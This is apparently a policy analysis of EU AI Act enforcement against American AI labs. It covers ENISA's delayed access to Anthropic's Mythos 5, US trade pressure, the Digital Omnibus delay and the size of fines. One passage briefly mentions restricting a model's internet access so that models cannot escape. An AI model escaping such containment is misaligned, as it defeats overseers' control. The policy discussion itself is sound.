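ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received Anthropic's strongest model for finding software flaws three months after Anthropic's chosen partners did. The EU had been seeking access to a Mythos model since at least May. By then, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its own cybersecurity model without being asked. KFGO reported that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, contrasted this offer with the Anthropic talks, which he called "good exchanges" but said were not far enough along for him to speculate about access. Commission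 officials planned to visit San Francisco on 28 May to ask for Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

Anthropic offered ENISA access in June. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported on 10 September that the agency had gained access to Mythos 5.

Nobody has publicly explained the whole delay. The June order against foreign users accounts for 18 of the roughly 90 days. After it ended, Anthropic was still discussing with the US government who else could have the model, so Washington probably had some say over the remaining weeks. Anthropic may also have wanted to check how ENISA would protect a tool so useful to attackers. Europe may have caused some of the delay itself. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that when OpenAI made its offer in May, the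 Commission had not decided which EU body should receive the access.

There is no sign that market leverage produced this result. The talks began before the Commission could compel anyone to provide access, and ENISA wanted the model mainly to defend computer systems, not to check whether Anthropic was obeying the Act. The EU was in effect a customer asking for a scarce product. Anthropic or the US government could also easily withdraw the EU's access.

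### American pressure and the Digital Omnibus

Washington has objected to European technology rules since early in Trump's second term. In April 2025 the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the draft Code of Practice. The Commission published the Code that July anyway, and most of the leading American labs signed it. In August Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. In November Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, visited Brussels and linked lower tariffs on steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules.

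The EU continued to enforce its rules for online platforms, fining X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million in December 2025. Later that month, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed those rules, from entering the United States. The episode shows that Washington will retaliate even over technology regulation that doesn't involve frontier models.

During these months, the EU passed a law, the Digital Omnibus, that postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems that are part of regulated products, the rules will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

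The postponement looks more like a response to European industry than a concession to Trump. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. The official reason for the delay, given in a Council of the EU document, was that technical standards and other help for companies were not ready. The European Commission also presented the changes as a way to cut costs for businesses. It proposed the Omnibus five days before Lutnick's November offer, so the offer cannot have caused the proposal, though earlier American threats might have contributed.

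| Change or decision | Who wanted it | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules postponed by 12 to 16 months | European companies, with American support | Any company that sells or uses such systems in Europe |
| Duties for general-purpose models kept on schedule | Supporters of the Act | Neither Washington nor the labs |
| More supervision moved to the AI Office | The Commission | Companies that prefer one regulator to 27 |
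| Code of Practice published despite American objections | The Commission | Neither Washington nor Meta |

The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which would have been the obvious concession if Brussels had wanted to satisfy Washington about frontier AI, since they fall most heavily on American labs. Brussels could still make less visible concessions, such as investigating slowly or choosing not to ask certain questions. The three or four months between the announcement of the first information requests and a possible formal investigation could reflect fear of retaliation, but they could also reflect the workload of a team of about 40 people handling difficult cases for the first time.

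### What compliance has cost the labs

| Cost to the lab | What the EU has obtained | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | Code signatures in 2025; some incident reports; replies from OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026 | Meta's signature; OpenAI's report on the May incident; some training-data summaries |
| Testing or access | OpenAI's offer of model access in May 2026; ENISA's use of Mythos 5 from September | Any known compulsory evaluation by the Commission |
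| Delay | Nothing, because the Commission has publicly demanded none | – |
| Limit on development | Nothing, because the Commission has publicly demanded none | – |

Complying with the Code could become more burdensome for the labs than the table suggests. Its signatories promised to reassess risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable, which could require holding back a model. For now, the labs make most of those judgements themselves.

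This record is evidence against the strong version of the argument, that military stakes prevent the EU from obtaining even a copyright policy. American labs have signed, reported and replied while the Pentagon calls military AI a race. A defender of the strong version could answer that Washington does not yet believe AI will be decisive, so this record does not test the argument.

But the same record cannot distinguish the weak version from its denial, which is that a large enough market can also obtain concessions that weaken a lab's strategic position. Under either view, we would expect a lab to fill in a questionnaire to keep billions of dollars in sales. If someone puts the probability at 95 per cent under both, seeing the lab answer the Commission's questions gives them no reason to change their mind. A lab's response to a demand for a six-month halt in training would be far more informative.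 If the chance of compliance were 10 per cent under the weak version and 60 per cent under its denial, compliance would shift the odds sixfold against the weak version.

The first demand to affect development may be mild. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until its developer had fixed the safety problems. That might slow some tests, but the labs also want to stop their models escaping, so accepting the restriction would not show that they valued Europe's market more than a military lead. Officials should be just as careful about treating a pause offered in a settlement as a concession. Anthropic has already delayed its next training run by at least six weeks for its own reasons, so promising Brussels the same delay would not require it to wait any longer.

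### Would full enforcement work?

Pour Demain, two other organisations and researchers including Stuart Russell have urged EU leaders to use every power in the AI Act, up to fines and removal from the market. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on what labs report about themselves, so the EU also needs staff who can check claims about computing power and test results. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office already has the legal powers but lacks money, expertise and political support.

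Past enforcement gives this view some support. Christoph notes that the Commission opened a case against X within months of its platform rules taking effect, and that other platforms began to take the rules more seriously before the Commission had fined anyone. In September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk also backed Amodei's call to pace development. Lab leaders might therefore accept a European limit that also bound their competitors, though the US government would probably object unless the limit bound Chinese labs too.

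Enforcement might fail because the fines could be too small to make a lab comply. Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026 was about $33 billion. If its fourth quarter matches its third, in 2027 the Commission could fine it at most about $1.5 billion for a single breach. Instead of complying or leaving, a lab could then stay in the market and pay the fine. On the earlier model's figures, paying once would be cheaper than obeying any demand with a Δp above about 0.026 per cent, compared with a threshold of 0.14 per cent for leaving the market for a year. To make a lab accept a costly demand, the Commission would therefore have to fine it repeatedly or threaten to remove its models.

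Pandit points out that a company can get around removal by shutting down the model that caused the trouble and switching to another, which regulators would then have to examine from the start. Labs release new models every few months, while the case against X took two years to produce a fine. Labs can also appeal to the Court of Justice of the EU, which can cancel or change a fine, and the doubts about whether the Act covers testing would give them a serious argument.

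Europe's own need for the models may be a bigger obstacle. If the Commission banned Anthropic's products after a dispute, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could lose access to Mythos 5 while attackers kept whatever comparable tools they had. Washington might also end that access if it thought the EU was trying to slow an American lab. The Commission could reduce the risk by banning only commercial sales, but a lab that loses its European revenue has little reason to keep helping the agency.

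Supporters of enforcement reasonably answer that these dangers grow if the Commission waits. The labs still need foreign revenue to pay for computing power, and Europeans can still turn to other suppliers for much of their work. American politics may also help for a while. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that Brussels is renewing its push for global AI rules after Democrats, helped by voters' worries about AI, won both chambers of Congress in November. But Trump still controls export licences and most tariffs, and Brussels has so far failed to win him over.
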